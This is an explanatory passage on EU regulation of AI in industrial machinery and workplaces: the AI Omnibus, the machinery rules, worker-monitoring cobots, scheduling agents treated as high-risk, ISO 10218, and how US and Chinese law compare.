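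Industry had asked for the move to avoid checking the same machine twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from the digital industry's trade association, puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer. That figure is an upper limit and comes from a report by the German AI Association and an investor's institute. Still, paying for two overlapping assessments of one sensor does little to protect the worker beside it. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, also supported the move, but preferred keeping the old rules to a complicated compromise.

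Trade unions see a loss of protection. An article for the European Trade Union Confederation on the website Social Europe describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so its emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The article criticises the two years that machinery makers now have without equivalent AI rules, and argues that standards can explain a legal duty but can't create one.

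IndustriAll Europe, which represents workers in manufacturing, mining and energy, adds that earlier negotiations had already cut the number of machine types that need an outside assessment from 25 to six.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in other products to 2 August 2028, so machinery isn't behind them, although the duties were originally due to begin in August 2027. Two of the six remaining categories are safety components that use self-evolving machine learning and machines with such systems built in, so the AI that unions worry about most still goes to an outside assessor. The forklift's brake would also still count as a safety component. The Omnibus excludes from that term AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or quality control, including the inspection AI at the electronics bench in its ordinary use,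 but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The final text doesn't contain the exception VDMA proposed for components that a machine needs to function.

The unions' point about content is harder to answer. Nobody knows yet how completely the delegated acts will carry over the AI Act's requirements, and the list in the Omnibus leaves out the Act's duties on employers, such as telling workers before a high-risk system enters the workplace. Manufacturers may have to build machines that people can oversee, but that duty doesn't require the plant to give anyone time to do so.

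### Sensors that help and watch

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, points out in *The AI Omnibus* that machinery law deals with physical safety, but AI in machines can also affect the pace of work, decide who does which task, and monitor people. For example, the sensor data that helps a robot adapt to a worker can also be used to monitor that worker.

A cobot that estimates a worker's fatigue could slow down or take over more of the lifting late in a shift. Pereira and colleagues describe a study by Mohapatra and others, who predicted the physical fatigue of 43 workers in a real manufacturing plant from their heart signals, skin temperature and movements. Models trained on one demographic group did significantly worse on others, so a cobot might ease the load for younger workers but miss signs of fatigue in older ones. With cameras, workers don't have to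 wear sensors, but researchers have mostly tested cameras under controlled conditions, without the obstructions and changing light of a real shop floor.

The survey also mentions RT-PROFASY, a platform that combines physiological and production data for managers to analyse afterwards but doesn't change the work itself. This is bad for the worker, who is monitored without getting any relief. Other systems let a robot respond immediately to a person's mental load, which doesn't require reporting it to anyone.

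A plant can keep the data on the cobot, delete it after a few seconds and give managers no access, but some information still leaks. If the cobot slows whenever it estimates that the assembler is tired, the bench's output record shows when she was tired. Letting her choose the slower pace herself, without losing pay, removes most of that risk, and her judgment may also be more accurate than the sensors.

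Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover fatigue detectors, because fatigue counts as a physical state, not an emotion. Whether it covers stress detectors is less clear.

### Agents that assign and judge work

The AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is intended to allocate tasks based on people's individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. A scheduling agent that learns which assembler is fastest and gives her the rush orders fits this description, but one that sorts jobs by due date does not. Software that ranks workers by their handover times also fits, even if the data come from a cobot.

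Employers who use such systems will have to do the following:

- Give the job of overseeing the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months.
- Inform workers and their representatives before using it.
- Tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Losing a promotion would probably qualify, but moving to another bench for the afternoon probably wouldn't. It is therefore still mostly up to the plant how the scheduling agent explains its decisions.

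These duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the Omnibus extends the exemption to every later copy of the same type and model. A plant could therefore install a scheduling agent in 2029 and owe its workers none of these duties, if that model was on the market by the deadline. But language-model agents change often, so they may not keep the exemption for long.

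Unions want a separate law on AI at work. IndustriAll Europe's demands include a mandatory risk assessment before deployment, and the European Trade Union Confederation wants the rules in the European Union's planned Quality Jobs Act.

| Date | What applies in the European Union | Agents it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work, duty on AI literacy | Any AI |
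| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Cobots, mobile robots, humanoids |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in employment | Software that assigns tasks by personal traits or judges performance |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | AI with a safety function in machines |

### Standards, the United States and China

Engineers mostly meet these duties through standards. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part for robot makers and one for those who install robots in a workplace. It states how reliable each safety function must be more explicitly than the previous edition did, and it adds cybersecurity requirements. It also uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because safety depends on the tool, the part and the layout as well as the arm, so the installer can't rely on the arm's certificate alone.

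The standard is voluntary. In the European Union, it creates a legal presumption of safety only for the requirements it covers, and only once the Commission has officially listed it. It does not cover the reasons a robot gives or the quality of an AI's decisions. Its stopping rules are written for robots that stay upright without power, so ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance.

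The United States has no federal safety regulation specific to industrial robots. Employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, guard dangerous machinery, and lock off its power before maintenance. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but inspectors can use such standards as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard. No federal rule requires a robot to communicate what it will do or why. Some states regulate AI in employment decisions. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois employers have had to notify workers when they use AI for decisions such as promotion or discipline. For an American assembly worker, a union contract is often a more practical way to gain the right to overrule a scheduling agent.

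China has national standards based on earlier editions of the international ones. Its Work Safety Law requires employers to give workers special safety training when they bring in new technology or equipment. It also gives workers the right to stop work and leave when an emergency directly endangers them, and forbids employers to cut their pay or dismiss them for it. This protects a worker who walks away from a dangerous robot arm, and workers need the same kind of protection to use a stop button, but it doesn't help them question an inspection score. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require fair treatment of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns, but they are aimed at online platforms such as food delivery, so an assembler whose scheduling agent sends her to another bench would have trouble relying on them.
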